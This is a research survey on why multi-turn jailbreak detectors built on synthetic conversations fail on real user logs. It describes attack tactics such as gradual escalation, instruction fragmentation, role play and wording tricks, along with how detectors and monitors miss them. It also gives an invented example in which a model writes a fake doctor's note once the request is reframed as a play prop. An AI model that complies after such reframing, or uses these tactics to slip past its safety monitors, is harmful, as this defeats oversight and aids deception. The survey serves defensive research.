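# Why jailbreak detectors built on synthetic conversations can fail on real user logs

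## Multi-turn jailbreaks, detectors and the two kinds of data

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model produce output that its developer has prohibited, such as instructions for a crime. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages. Companies that run chatbots use detectors to catch these conversations, and they need examples of both attacks and ordinary conversations to build one. Real examples are hard to get, so developers often have a language model write them. A detector built on these synthetic conversations can do very well when tested on similar ones and still fail on the conversations of actual users.

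Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran one detector on the same 537 human-written attacks twice, each time against a different set of harmless conversations. The first set was 183 chats that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated on subjects like cooking and travel. The detector scored a random attack above a random chat from this set about 98% of the time. The second set was 2,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and the figure fell to 76%. At the same cut-off score, the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the generated chats and 90.9% of the real ones. Most of the generated chats had only two turns, while the real ones matched the attacks in length, so length explains some unknown part of the drop in performance.

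Other kinds of detector have the same problem. In *Latent Adversarial Detection*, Kulkarni (2026) found that a probe trained only on generated conversations had a false positive rate of 99.1% on real ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of detectors for cyber misuse, lists changes in the data as an unsolved problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

### How the attacks and the detectors work

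*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes two common multi-turn methods. An attacker can split a forbidden question into less harmful parts and ask them one at a time, or start with something innocent and gradually steer the conversation towards the harmful topic, as in the Crescendo attack.

One of Kulkarni's generated conversations has 20 messages and starts with a question about delivery routes. The user asks about customs inspections in message 9, about a logistics partner with "more flexible" customs processes in message 13, and how someone would falsify shipping manifests in message 15. Message 15 is the first adversarial turn, or onset. Messages 9 to 14 are pivoting turns, which steer towards a harmful request without yet making one. A reader who saw any of them alone would have little reason to object.

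In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced attackers, who reached success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated, single-message attacks. About 92% of the successful attempts on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, took more than one turn.

Detectors differ in what they examine. A text classifier is a model, usually small, that developers train on labelled messages to estimate the probability that a new message is an attack. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that checks a conversation against written rules. It interprets text better than a small classifier but costs more to run.

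Probes look inside the model under attack. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as its input. Kulkarni's records a long list of numbers from one middle layer after every user turn, adds five measures of how those numbers have moved during the conversation, and passes the lot to a set of decision trees. A gradient probe works from the changes that a given reply would require in the model's parameters. The one that Sheta and Masoudi tested, GradSafe, pairs the user's message with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe messages tend to produce similar gradients on a small set of parameters, so the score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient and a stored average from known unsafe prompts:

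S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g_unsafe)

Both kinds of probe need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses another provider's model through a standard API cannot run them.

### Synthetic conversations, red-team conversations and user logs

A synthetic conversation is one that a language model wrote or simulated, or that a program filled in from a template. In a red-team conversation, a person attacks a model because someone asked or paid them to. A user log records a real person using a deployed chatbot for their own purposes. Red-team conversations and user logs both come from humans, but treating them as the same could be a mistake, because a professional with half an hour to break a model may not behave like a member of the public who is bored, curious or malicious.

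Benchmarks mix synthetic text, red-team prompts and user logs. To go beyond synthetic scenarios, *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) takes attack prompts from red-teamers, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate the missing replies, and draws benign conversations from user logs. Its test is more realistic than a fully generated one, but none of the attacks come from ordinary users.

Three public collections recur throughout the research:

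- LMSYS-Chat-1M holds one million conversations with 25 models, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected on a free website between April and August 2023. Conversations average two turns. They are user logs, though of a particular kind: *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models.
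- WildChat holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish the transcripts, and about 41% of the conversations have more than one turn. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, needs more care, since *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and dropped everything from September 2024 on.
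- Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is the red-team collection of Li and colleagues: 537 successful attacks with 2,912 prompts. It has no benign conversations, and the team removed the models' replies before release.

Even with two million logs available, researchers generate synthetic data, partly because attacks are scarce. Chatbot developers produce benign conversations simply by using their product, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas an attack takes deliberate effort and some knowledge of technique. Hiring people to write attacks is expensive, and Li and colleagues put the cost of human red-teaming at orders of magnitude above that of automated attacks. Another reason is variety. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, a 2026 paper, combines real safe conversations with partly synthetic attacks on the grounds that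 no single collection covers all the known multi-turn strategies.

The largest stores of real attacks are also private. Commercial providers hold vast numbers of user queries and, according to Zheng and colleagues, withhold them for competitive reasons.

To judge whether a detector fired in time, a researcher must know at which turn the attack began, and raw logs do not include this information. A model that generates synthetic conversations can label the turns as it writes them. Kulkarni instructed the language model Qwen3-235B to mark each turn of its own conversations as benign, pivoting or adversarial. Three other language models then labelled a sample of the turns, and their agreement with Qwen3-235B was between 0.66 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That agreement is respectable, but it does not show whether human readers would label the turns the same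 way.

### Why a good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold

Most detectors output a score and flag anything that scores above a chosen threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that do. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

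Suppose a developer tests a detector on five synthetic attacks and five synthetic benign conversations, and sets the threshold at 40. On real conversations, every score is 30 points higher.

| Test | Attack scores | Benign scores | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 70, 65, 60, 55, 35 | 45, 30, 25, 20, 15 | 80% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Real | 100, 95, 90, 85, 65 | 75, 60, 55, 50, 45 | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

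Each test has 25 possible pairs of one attack and one benign conversation. The attack scores higher in 24 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96 in both tests. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 30 to every score doesn't change it. The false positive rate can change, because it depends on how many benign scores are above a fixed threshold. If every score had dropped by 30 instead, the detector would have caught no attacks, and the AUROC would still have been 0.96.

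On LMSYS-Chat-1M, Kulkarni's probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 but caught only 52% to 58% of the attack conversations at a fixed threshold of 0.5. (The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the AUROC ranks single turns and the detection rate counts whole conversations.) Sheta and Masoudi's detector failed in both its ranking and its threshold. With a new threshold, chosen on the real conversations to flag 10% of the benign ones, it caught 40% of the attacks. Resetting the threshold therefore fixes the mass false alarms but cannot improve the ranking.

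Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition under which a threshold carries over to new attacks. The operator calibrates on n attacks and chooses the least strict threshold at which the detector stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the target detection rate. For 99 attacks and a target of 90%, that means 90 of the 99. The detector will then stop a new attack in time with probability at least γ, provided the new attack is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same pool. Attacks by a language model and attacks by the public don't come from the same pool, so a threshold calibrated on a language model's attacks has no such guarantee for the public's. The guarantee also doesn't limit false positives, since a detector that halts every conversation at the start satisfies it.

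A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per conversation. Many detectors score each turn and flag the conversation if any turn crosses the threshold, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. When Kulkarni ran the text classifier PromptGuard on a mixed test set, it flagged 3.5% of benign turns but 16.1% of benign conversations.

### Four changes behind the gap

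A synthetic test set and a user log can differ in their benign conversations, their attacks, the proportion of conversations that are attacks, and what the label means. Swapping one dataset for another usually changes several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change made the detector perform worse.

Benign conversations from real users are less tidy and on-topic than synthetic ones, and include role play, emotional outbursts and policy-sensitive questions. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge, it wrongly halted none of their generated benign conversations but 13% to 14% of those from WildChat. The judge answers yes or no and has no adjustable threshold, so these errors cannot come from a threshold that transferred badly.

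Generated and real attacks can differ in strategy, wording and timing. In Kulkarni's data, the first adversarial turn comes on average about 81% of the way through a generated attack, but only about a quarter of the way through one from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A detector trained on attacks that build up slowly may miss a user who makes a harmful request openly in the second message.

The share of attacks in the data affects how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if the detector performs exactly as before. Attacks make up three quarters of Kulkarni's generated test set, whereas in LMSYS-Chat-1M a moderation tool flagged about 5% of conversations. If 7,500 of 10,000 conversations are attacks, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% raises 6,750 correct alarms and 125 false ones. If only 500 are attacks, it raises 450 correct alarms and 475 false ones, so just over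 half of its alarms are false. The share of attacks can also distort the choice of threshold. Sheta and Masoudi chose theirs to maximise F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, on a set with 537 attacks and 183 benign chats. With so few benign chats, false alarms reduce F1 only slightly, which favours a low threshold.

Finally, a label may mean different things in synthetic data and in real logs. The generator in Kulkarni's study labelled a turn adversarial if it made an overt harmful request as part of a planned attack. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues count a jailbreak "attempt" wherever OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user's message, so a sexually explicit message counts even if it uses no trick to get round the model's rules. In WildChat, sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that the same tool flagged. The label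 also depends on which tool is used: the two that Zhao and colleagues ran over WildChat flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of user turns, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Sheta and Masoudi found jailbreak templates among their "benign" WildChat conversations and kept them as part of real traffic, so some of the alarms counted as false in that 90.9% may have been correct.

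## When the first adversarial turn appears in generated and in real conversations

In Kulkarni's generated attacks, the first adversarial turn comes on average 81% of the way through the conversation, compared with 26% or 27% in the attacks from LMSYS-Chat-1M (the paper gives both figures). Kulkarni concludes that real users attack earlier than generated ones. That may be true, but Kulkarni built the two sets of conversations in different ways and labelled them by different rules, and both choices affect the averages.

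### How Kulkarni built and labelled the two sets

Qwen3-235B wrote the 1,922 generated conversations. Each prompt specified a category, a target number of turns, how many turns should have each label, and one of 20 subject areas. Six of the categories are attacks, such as gradual escalation, trust building and splitting a harmful plan into fragments. The other four are benign but deliberately close to the attacks in subject. In one, a consultant advises a client on securing smart-home devices.

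Qwen3-235B labelled the assistant's messages as well as the user's, so a reply that complies with a harmful request also counts as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the labels on a sample of 531 turns from 50 conversations. These three judges agreed with one another (0.75 to 0.78) more than with Qwen3-235B (0.66 to 0.69). They were least reliable on pivoting turns, recognising 65% to 86% of them, depending on the judge, compared with 80% to 89% of adversarial turns.

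Disagreements like these could move the onset by a turn or two, but they cannot explain the gap. One turn is about 8% of a 12-turn conversation, so the labels would have to be off by more than six turns on average to move the onset from 26% to 81%.

The real set has 2,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least seven user turns. Kulkarni counted a turn as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the message. By that rule, 415 conversations have at least one adversarial turn. The real set has no pivoting label because the tool only marks messages as flagged or not flagged.

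### The 81% is largely an instruction

Kulkarni's example prompt, for a gradual-escalation attack, specifies 5 to 7 benign turns, 2 to 3 pivoting turns and 2 to 3 adversarial turns. The general instructions add that the user should steer gradually towards the harmful goal, which puts the adversarial turns at the end. The midpoints of the three ranges give:

- length of the conversation: 6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 11 turns
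- turns before the first adversarial one: 6 + 2.5 = 8.5
- position of the first adversarial turn: 9.5 out of 11, or 86%

If relative onset means the share of the conversation before the attack starts, it is 8.5 out of 11, or 77%. The measured average of 81% lies between the two results.

The prompt's ranges force the attack to start late in the conversation. With the fewest early turns and the most adversarial turns allowed, it starts at turn 8 of 10, or 80%. With the most early turns and the fewest adversarial turns, it starts at turn 11 of 12, or 92%. The other five attack categories may have had different quotas, but the average for all six is about what this one prompt would produce.

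Kulkarni also generated 329 conversations with a different prompt, which called for a pivoting phase of at least four to six turns. The average number of pivoting turns rose from 1.9 to 6.7, so Qwen3-235B changes the timing of an attack when its instructions change. A prompt for one benign turn followed by ten adversarial ones would presumably have produced an average onset of about 18%. The 81% is therefore weak evidence about when a language model would start an attack without instructions about timing.

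If the pivoting turns count as part of the attack, the attack starts earlier, but still much later than in the LMSYS sample. At the midpoints of the ranges in the example prompt, the first pivoting turn is turn 7 of 11, or 64% of the way through the conversation.

One of Kulkarni's printed examples also has an odd turn label. In this 14-message conversation, the first message labelled adversarial is message 12, in which the assistant refuses to help. The question it refuses to answer, about how someone might avoid triggering a monitoring system, is labelled only as pivoting. If only user messages counted, the first adversarial message would be message 13.

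### What the LMSYS figure measures

The average LMSYS conversation has two turns, so a sample of conversations with at least seven user turns is far from typical. Relative onset depends on conversation length. An attack that starts in the user's second message has an onset of 100% if the user stops there, and 10% if the user sends 20 messages in total. In a conversation with three user messages, the earliest possible onset is 33%, which is already later than Kulkarni's average of 26%, so that average could only have come from fairly long conversations.

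The filter also removes many attacks. Sheta and Masoudi describe 149 successful attacks with an average of 3.13 user turns, and the filter would have kept only the longest, which had seven. It would also have removed a typical human attack in MHJ, where the average is 5.4 prompts. Many of Kulkarni's own generated conversations would have been removed too, because their turn counts include the assistant's messages, so a conversation of 10 to 14 turns has only five to seven user messages.

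The average onsets of 81% in generated conversations and 26% in real ones can describe attacks that start at about the same point. In a generated conversation of 12 messages, counting both the user's and the assistant's, 81% is roughly message 10, in the fifth exchange. In a real conversation with 20 user messages, 26% is also about the user's fifth message. The percentages differ because the real user sent another 15 messages, while the generated conversation ended soon after the harmful request.

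Another problem is that the moderation flag marks content rather than jailbreak attempts. A 20-message conversation that opens with a request for an explicit story and continues it has an onset of 5%. If a careful attacker never sends an offensive message, the conversation may have no onset, and Kulkarni's rule would label it benign. The generated set imitates slow, covert attacks, which are the kind a content filter is most likely to miss. The rule therefore tends to remove late attacks from the real sample, which makes the average onset earlier.

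A rough calculation shows how little the 26% may reveal about users' timing. About 5% of the turns in Kulkarni's LMSYS test data are flagged, and about 21% of the conversations contain a flagged turn. If the flagged conversations are as long as the others, roughly a quarter of their turns are flagged, or two to three in every ten. When k flagged turns fall at random positions among n turns, the first one comes on average at position

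(n + 1) / (k + 1)

For a ten-turn conversation, this formula puts the first flag at turn 3.7 on average with two flags and 2.8 with three, a relative onset of 37% or 28%. Real users' first flags come only slightly earlier than that. For the generated attacks, the formula gives 27% to 36% if their two or three adversarial turns fell at random among 11. Most of the gap between the generated onset of 81% and the real onset of 26% seems to arise because Qwen3-235B put all the adversarial turns at the end, while flagged messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M are spread through the conversation. The estimate assumes that every flagged conversation has a similar number of flags. If many have only one, the onset expected by chance would be later, and the real onset would be early by a wider margin.

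Kulkarni also suggests that the two sets differ because they represent different kinds of attacker. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023 and show people making opportunistic attempts without much method. Kulkarni modelled the generated attacks on Crescendo and on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks in stages, and expects such structured attacks to become more common. The choice of model may also matter. Nearly half of the sampled conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and a user who gets an answer to a blunt request has no reason to lead up to it slowly.

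Real users probably reach objectionable content earlier than Kulkarni's generated attackers, given how late the prompt placed it. The size of the difference is much less certain, so 26% isn't a reliable estimate of where a real jailbreak typically starts.

### Five definitions of onset

Kulkarni defines onset as the first overt harmful request for one average and as the first moderation flag for the other. Other researchers use at least three more definitions.

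Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, look for the earliest turn that enables harm. They write it as

t* = min{ t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1 }

Here g is the attacker's goal, and x_t is the conversation up to turn t, including the reply the model is about to send. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve the goal with the information in x_t. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite. This onset depends on the model as well as the user. If two people send the same messages and the model gives the first general advice and the second detailed steps, only the second conversation has an onset.

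A fourth definition of onset is the turn at which the model first fails. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) use it in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* because they want to predict a failure before it happens. In one of their examples, the first four turns are about preventing vehicle theft, the fifth is about weaknesses in vehicle security, and in the sixth the model produces a procedure for stealing a vehicle. The onset is turn 6, although a reader might well have become suspicious at turn 5. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, similarly groups its attacks by the number of turns they need to succeed, from two to six.

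Finally, a template can determine in advance where the first adversarial turn appears. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, one type of attack has a single adversarial turn at a random late position in an otherwise benign conversation. Another type stays harmless until the last message, in which the user asks for the discussion to be rewritten as something harmful. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar method for conversations that sound dangerous but are acceptable. Its dataset starts from 600 sensitive requests that a model ought to answer. Each request is preceded by at most three exchanges that lead up to it, so it is always the user's final message.

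An invented example shows how far apart these definitions can place the first adversarial turn. Suppose a user wants a fake doctor's note and sends eight messages. In the first, the user asks what a real note contains. In the second, the user jokes about wanting to strangle their boss, and a moderation tool flags the message as violent. The third and fourth are about how clinics lay out their letters and whether employers phone to check. In the fifth, the user openly asks for a note for an illness that never happened, and the model refuses. In the sixth, the user claims the note is a prop for a play, and the model writes the opening lines. After the seventh, the model completes the text, which is now good enough to fool an employer. In the eighth, the user asks the model to put everything on one page.

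The last column of the table gives the lead time of a detector that raises its alarm at message 6. Kulkarni defines lead time as the onset minus the turn of the alarm, so a positive number means the alarm came before the onset.

| Definition of onset | Message | Relative onset | Lead time of an alarm at message 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderation flag | 2 | 25% | −4 |
| First overt harmful request | 5 | 63% | −1 |
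| First model failure | 6 | 75% | 0 |
| Earliest turn that enables harm | 7 | 88% | +1 |
| Final turn, preset by a template | 8 | 100% | +2 |

The same alarm is four messages late by one definition of onset and two messages early by another, so lead times from different studies are comparable only if the studies define onset the same way. The first two rows use the definitions behind Kulkarni's 26% and 81%, and here they give 25% and 63% for a single user's conversation.

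The model's replies affect only some of the rows. If the model had refused every request from message 5 onwards, the flag and the overt request would stay where they are, but there would be no model failure and no turn that enables harm.

### Timing in MTID

Shen and colleagues applied their definition in the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID), which has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker called CKA produced the harmful ones. Given a harmful goal, it sends several possible questions to the target model. A judge model then checks whether the information gathered so far is enough to achieve the goal. If it isn't, CKA continues from the most promising point. If the target refuses, CKA goes back and tries another route. When an attempt succeeds, the dataset keeps the path from the first question to the successful one and labels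 its last turn t*.

Because each MTID conversation stops at the decisive turn, the relative onset is always 100%. The researchers also discarded attacks with fewer than two turns, so no attack in the dataset succeeds at turn 1. MTID can help a detector learn what the decisive turn looks like, but the position of that turn results from how the researchers built the data.

Shen and colleagues checked their labels more than is usual. They had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, confirm that the information was sufficient at t*, and they verified that it was not sufficient one turn earlier. They still describe t* as an estimate because the exact point depends on the judge and on what the attacker already knows, so a chemist may need one fewer answer than a beginner.

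Finding that turn is also hard for a detector. TurnGate, a monitor that Shen and colleagues trained on MTID, reads each reply before the user sees it and decides whether to block it. On harmful conversations from the same dataset, it blocked at exactly the right turn 41% of the time. It blocked too early in another 41% and failed to block in time in 18%. (Its performance on other kinds of attack comes later.)

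### When detectors first react

The turn at which a detector first reacts is indirect evidence of when the first adversarial turn appears, because it depends on the detector as well as the attack. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that combines the risk of the current message with the history of the conversation. They ran it against X-Teaming, an automated method in which several language models plan and revise an attack of up to seven turns.

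| First rejection | Defending Qwen2.5-7B | Defending Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| Turn 2 | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Turn 3 or later | 26.2% | 9.1% |

More than 70% of the attacks thus got past the first turn on both models. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that a defence needs to follow the whole conversation, because attackers make the first message look harmless. Part of the delay comes from the design of THRD, however. Its risk score for turn i is

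F(i) = R(i) + Λ(R(i)) · Ω(i − 1)

where R(i) is the risk of the current message on a scale from 1 to 5, Ω(i − 1) is the risk from the conversation up to the previous turn, and Λ reduces the weight of that history when the current message is already risky. The defence refuses when the score is above 3.5. At turn 1 there is no history, so only a message rated 4 or 5 by itself can trigger a refusal. From turn 2 the history can push a less obvious message over the line.

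The THRD results also suggest that generated attacks don't always start late. X-Teaming attacks are entirely machine-made, and the defence caught nearly all of them within three turns. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of a safeguard against manipulation in relationships, similarly found that generated dialogues most often first triggered the safeguard at turn 2. Dialogues by DeepSeek-v4-pro and Gemma triggered it at turn 1 more often than those by other models, so timing can evidently vary with the generator as well as the prompt.

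*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing human and machine openings. It describes a system that diverts suspicious requests to a decoy model. The system divides each message's risk score by the detection threshold to get a margin, and diverts the message if the margin is 1 or more. Jin had the language model GLM-5.3 write 14 attacks of three to five turns that begin innocently and end with the harmful request. Their average margin rose from 0.94 at the first turn, just too low to trigger a diversion, to 1.10 at the second and 1.51 by the fifth.

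Jin then tried four human-written Crescendo attacks from PyRIT, a toolkit for red-teaming. All four triggered the system with their first message, at margins between 1.15 and 1.40. On this evidence people seem to reveal themselves sooner than a language model does, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- There are only four human attacks, and they are scripts that researchers published to demonstrate a technique, not user logs.
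- The scripts deal with subjects such as the history of hate groups and of weapons, so the detector may have reacted to the subject and not to any sign of an attack.
- The same rule flagged 73% of the benign conversations, whose average margins were between 0.92 and 0.99 at every turn. An early alarm from such a sensitive detector means little.
- Jin later raised the threshold to 1.2 to reduce the false alarms. At that level, at least one of the four human openings would no longer have triggered the system.
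- Two other types of attack, which people had designed but GLM-5.3 wrote out, also triggered it at turn 1. The design of an attack may therefore matter more than who writes the words.

### What happens after a refusal

How a user reacts to a refusal affects every measure of relative onset, because it determines how long the conversation continues. Automated attackers usually try again. In Kulkarni's 14-message example, the user responds to a refusal by presenting the request as an auditor's test. Ma and colleagues found that retries sometimes work. THRD normally refuses everything after its first refusal. When they removed that rule in a test on Llama-3-8B, the share of successful attacks rose from 1.6% to 5.2%.

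After a refusal, CKA returns to an earlier point in the conversation and continues as though the refused question had never been asked. The conversations in MTID therefore leave out the attacker's failed attempts. A person using an ordinary chat window usually can't erase a refused question so completely, so a log of the same attack might show an open request at turn 2, a refusal, and then several attempts to rephrase the request. If onset is measured by the first overt request, it would be early in the log but late in the cleaned-up version.

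Refusals could also affect which real conversations reach Kulkarni's sample. The seven-turn minimum excludes users who make a harmful request in the first message and leave when refused. If they argue for another ten messages instead, the conversation stays in the sample with an onset of 9%. The LMSYS average therefore gives more weight to persistent users, and to those whose early requests succeeded, than to people who gave up.

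## How attack strategies and wording differ between generated and real conversations

Kulkarni's generated test set contains six kinds of attack, with 99 or 100 conversations of each. Real attackers are unlikely to divide their efforts so evenly. Kulkarni modelled the six kinds on staged cyberattacks by AI agents, so the list is a forecast of how future attackers might behave and may not describe current ones.

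The list has three categories besides gradual escalation, trust building and instruction fragmentation (splitting a harmful plan into separate questions). In context poisoning, the user cites invented research to gain authority. In role accumulation, the user adds one permissive role after another. In tool-use exploitation, the user moves from ordinary queries about a connected system to taking control of it.

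### Where the lists of strategies come from

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) also fixed the attack strategies for *SafeDialBench* in advance, but they had people write the attacks. Each annotator received a scenario, a subject and one of seven strategies, then wrote the user's messages one at a time in reply to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. These count as red-team conversations under this report's definition, even though language models wrote the assistant's half. The dataset contains 4,053 conversations, 2,016 in Chinese and 2,037 in English, and Kulkarni used 500 of them. Cao and colleagues give totals by subject (703 concern privacy, for instance) but not by strategy.

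Li and colleagues gave the MHJ red-teamers more freedom, letting them attack as they liked and then name the main tactic from a list of seven that had emerged over dozens of commercial projects. Of the 124 attacks that succeeded against a defence called RR, 40 used a direct request, the most common tactic. Another 32 used a series of harmless-looking turns that added up to a harmful request, and 28 hid the request among symbols, synonyms or innocent questions.

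These proportions depend heavily on which defence is attacked. Direct requests made up 53% of the successes against another defence, DERTA, but only 14% against a third, LAT. Attackers use the tactics that work against each defence, and the counts exclude failed attempts. The public version of MHJ will also have a different mix, because the team removed sensitive attacks before releasing it.

Gradual approaches are common among human red-teamers but not dominant, accounting for about a quarter of the successes against RR. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2025 study of a jailbreaking challenge, the most common technique among participants who used only one was placing the request in a harmless context (51 times), followed by tricks with words (41) and a gradual method called incremental poisoning (36).

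### Tactics from user logs, rewritten by language models

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to find out what ordinary users do. They started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, ran the prompts through a lightly safety-trained model, and kept only those that drew a harmful answer. This last step removed most of the plain requests and left about 16,850 prompts.

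The researchers read about 200 prompts and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled all the prompts, adding new tactics where the existing names did not fit. It found 105,438 instances, which clustering reduced to 5,688 distinct tactics. These include familiar tactics, such as role play or dictating the first words of the reply, and less well documented ones, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harmful material as a joke.

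The table compares these tactics with the three lists of strategies. The matches are approximate, and the numbers for MHJ are the successes against RR.

| Approach | Generated set | SafeDialBench | MHJ | Examples from user logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading up to the request | Gradual escalation (99), trust building (100), instruction fragmentation (100) | Topic change, probing question, reference attack | Hidden intention streamline (32) | Not searched: single messages only |
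| Supplying a role or a justification | Role accumulation (99), context poisoning (100) | Role play, scene construct, fallacy attack | Request framing (13) | Role play, detailed context, distorted ethical rules |
| Tricks of wording or format | None | Purpose reverse | Obfuscation (28), output format (5), echoing (3), injection (3) | Dictated opening for the reply, odd style rules |
| Misusing connected tools | Tool-use exploitation (99) | None | None | None |
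| Asking outright | None | None | Direct request (40) | Mostly filtered out |

Half of Kulkarni's generated attacks lead up to the request over several turns. Jiang and colleagues searched only single messages, so their results don't measure how often users do this. The most common tactic against RR is to ask outright, and neither of the lists that designers fixed in advance has a category for it.

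The prompts from user logs contain an average of 6.26 tactics each, compared with 3.93 to 4.68 for attacks by three automated methods and 1.77 for those in HH-RLHF, an older red-team collection. The filter had already removed most of the blunt requests from the user logs, and including them would have lowered the average, so these figures may overstate how much more inventive real users are than machines.

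The number of distinct tactics is also hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues found 5,688 tactics in about 16,850 prompts from the logs and 162 in 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attack method. A larger sample would contain more tactics even if the two sources were equally varied.

Some of the apparent inventiveness may also be copying, since users can paste in elaborate attacks that other people wrote. "Do Anything Now" (DAN)-type prompts, which people share online, contain 6.57 tactics on average, close to WildChat's 6.93.

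Jiang and colleagues then used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests, and a language model such as Mixtral-8x7B rewrote each one using two to seven tactics drawn at random. A prompt may therefore use a tactic from a WildChat user even though models wrote the request and the final wording, so neither "synthetic" nor "real" fully describes its origin. Drawing tactics at random also loses information about which ones users combine, and the rewriting loses how users phrase them.

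Later projects have moved further from the original users. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 strategies from WildJailbreak to 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. *MultiBreak* collected 2,201 multi-turn attacks from earlier datasets, including MHJ and SafeDialBench, trained language models to imitate them, and added the successful new attacks to the training data. After several rounds, it had 10,389 attacks.

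Human attacks therefore shaped MultiBreak, but rewriting removed some of their human qualities. When an attack worked on some models but not others, another language model rewrote it, with instructions to clarify ambiguous phrasing and make it more persuasive. A muddled message that a real person might send is less likely to keep its wording than a clear one.

### Structured attacks and opportunistic probing

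Kulkarni's contrast between structured generated attacks and opportunistic real ones rests partly on a measure called drift, the distance that the model's internal state moves between one user turn and the next:

d(t) = ‖v(t) − v(t − 1)‖

Here v(t) is the list of numbers the probe records at turn t. In the generated conversations, drift in attacks spikes to between 2 and 14 times the benign level. In the LMSYS conversations, it stays between 1.3 and 1.9 times the benign level, with no clear phases. Kulkarni interprets this to mean that a generated attacker moves through planned stages, each of which shifts the model's state sharply, while a real user tries one thing and then another.

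The ratios also depend on the benign conversations. Suppose an attack moves the model's state by 30 units in both datasets. If benign generated conversations move it by 5 units per turn, the ratio is 6. If benign real conversations change subject more often and move it by 20, the ratio is 1.5, even though the attacks are identical. This is plausible because Kulkarni gave each generated conversation a single subject area, whereas a real user can ask about a recipe and then about a spreadsheet.

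Kulkarni suggests a way to separate the two effects, but leaves it for future work. It would subtract the shift in a harmless conversation on the same topic:

Δ_intent(t) = Δ_attack(t) − Δ_control(t)

Without this correction, the drift figures show that the two datasets differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the attackers' strategies.

A much larger study gives some support to the idea that most real attempts are unsophisticated. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian analyzed about 104,000 conversations from six collections, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacking conference. They measured vocabulary, predictability, readability, coherence between turns and several other features.

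Jailbreak attempts differed negligibly from ordinary conversations on almost every measure. The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks had a Cliff's delta of 0.20. This is the chance that a random successful jailbreak is longer than a random ordinary conversation, minus the chance that it is shorter. If ties are rare, a delta of 0.20 means the jailbreak is longer about 60% of the time.

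The study's weak point is its definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt when the user's text scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and a success when the reply did too. Like the moderation flags in Kulkarni's LMSYS sample, this rule tends to miss polite, carefully planned attacks, which are the most likely to be complex.

Although the two DEF CON events drew on the same community, their conversation lengths differed by 0.45, more than twice the gap between successful jailbreaks and ordinary conversations. How organisers collect conversations can evidently affect length more than whether those conversations are attacks or harmless use.

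These results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. User logs may contain many blunt or abusive messages and fewer elaborate prompts, some of them copied. If so, a study that filters out the blunt messages will find much more ingenuity than one that counts them.

### How simulated users write

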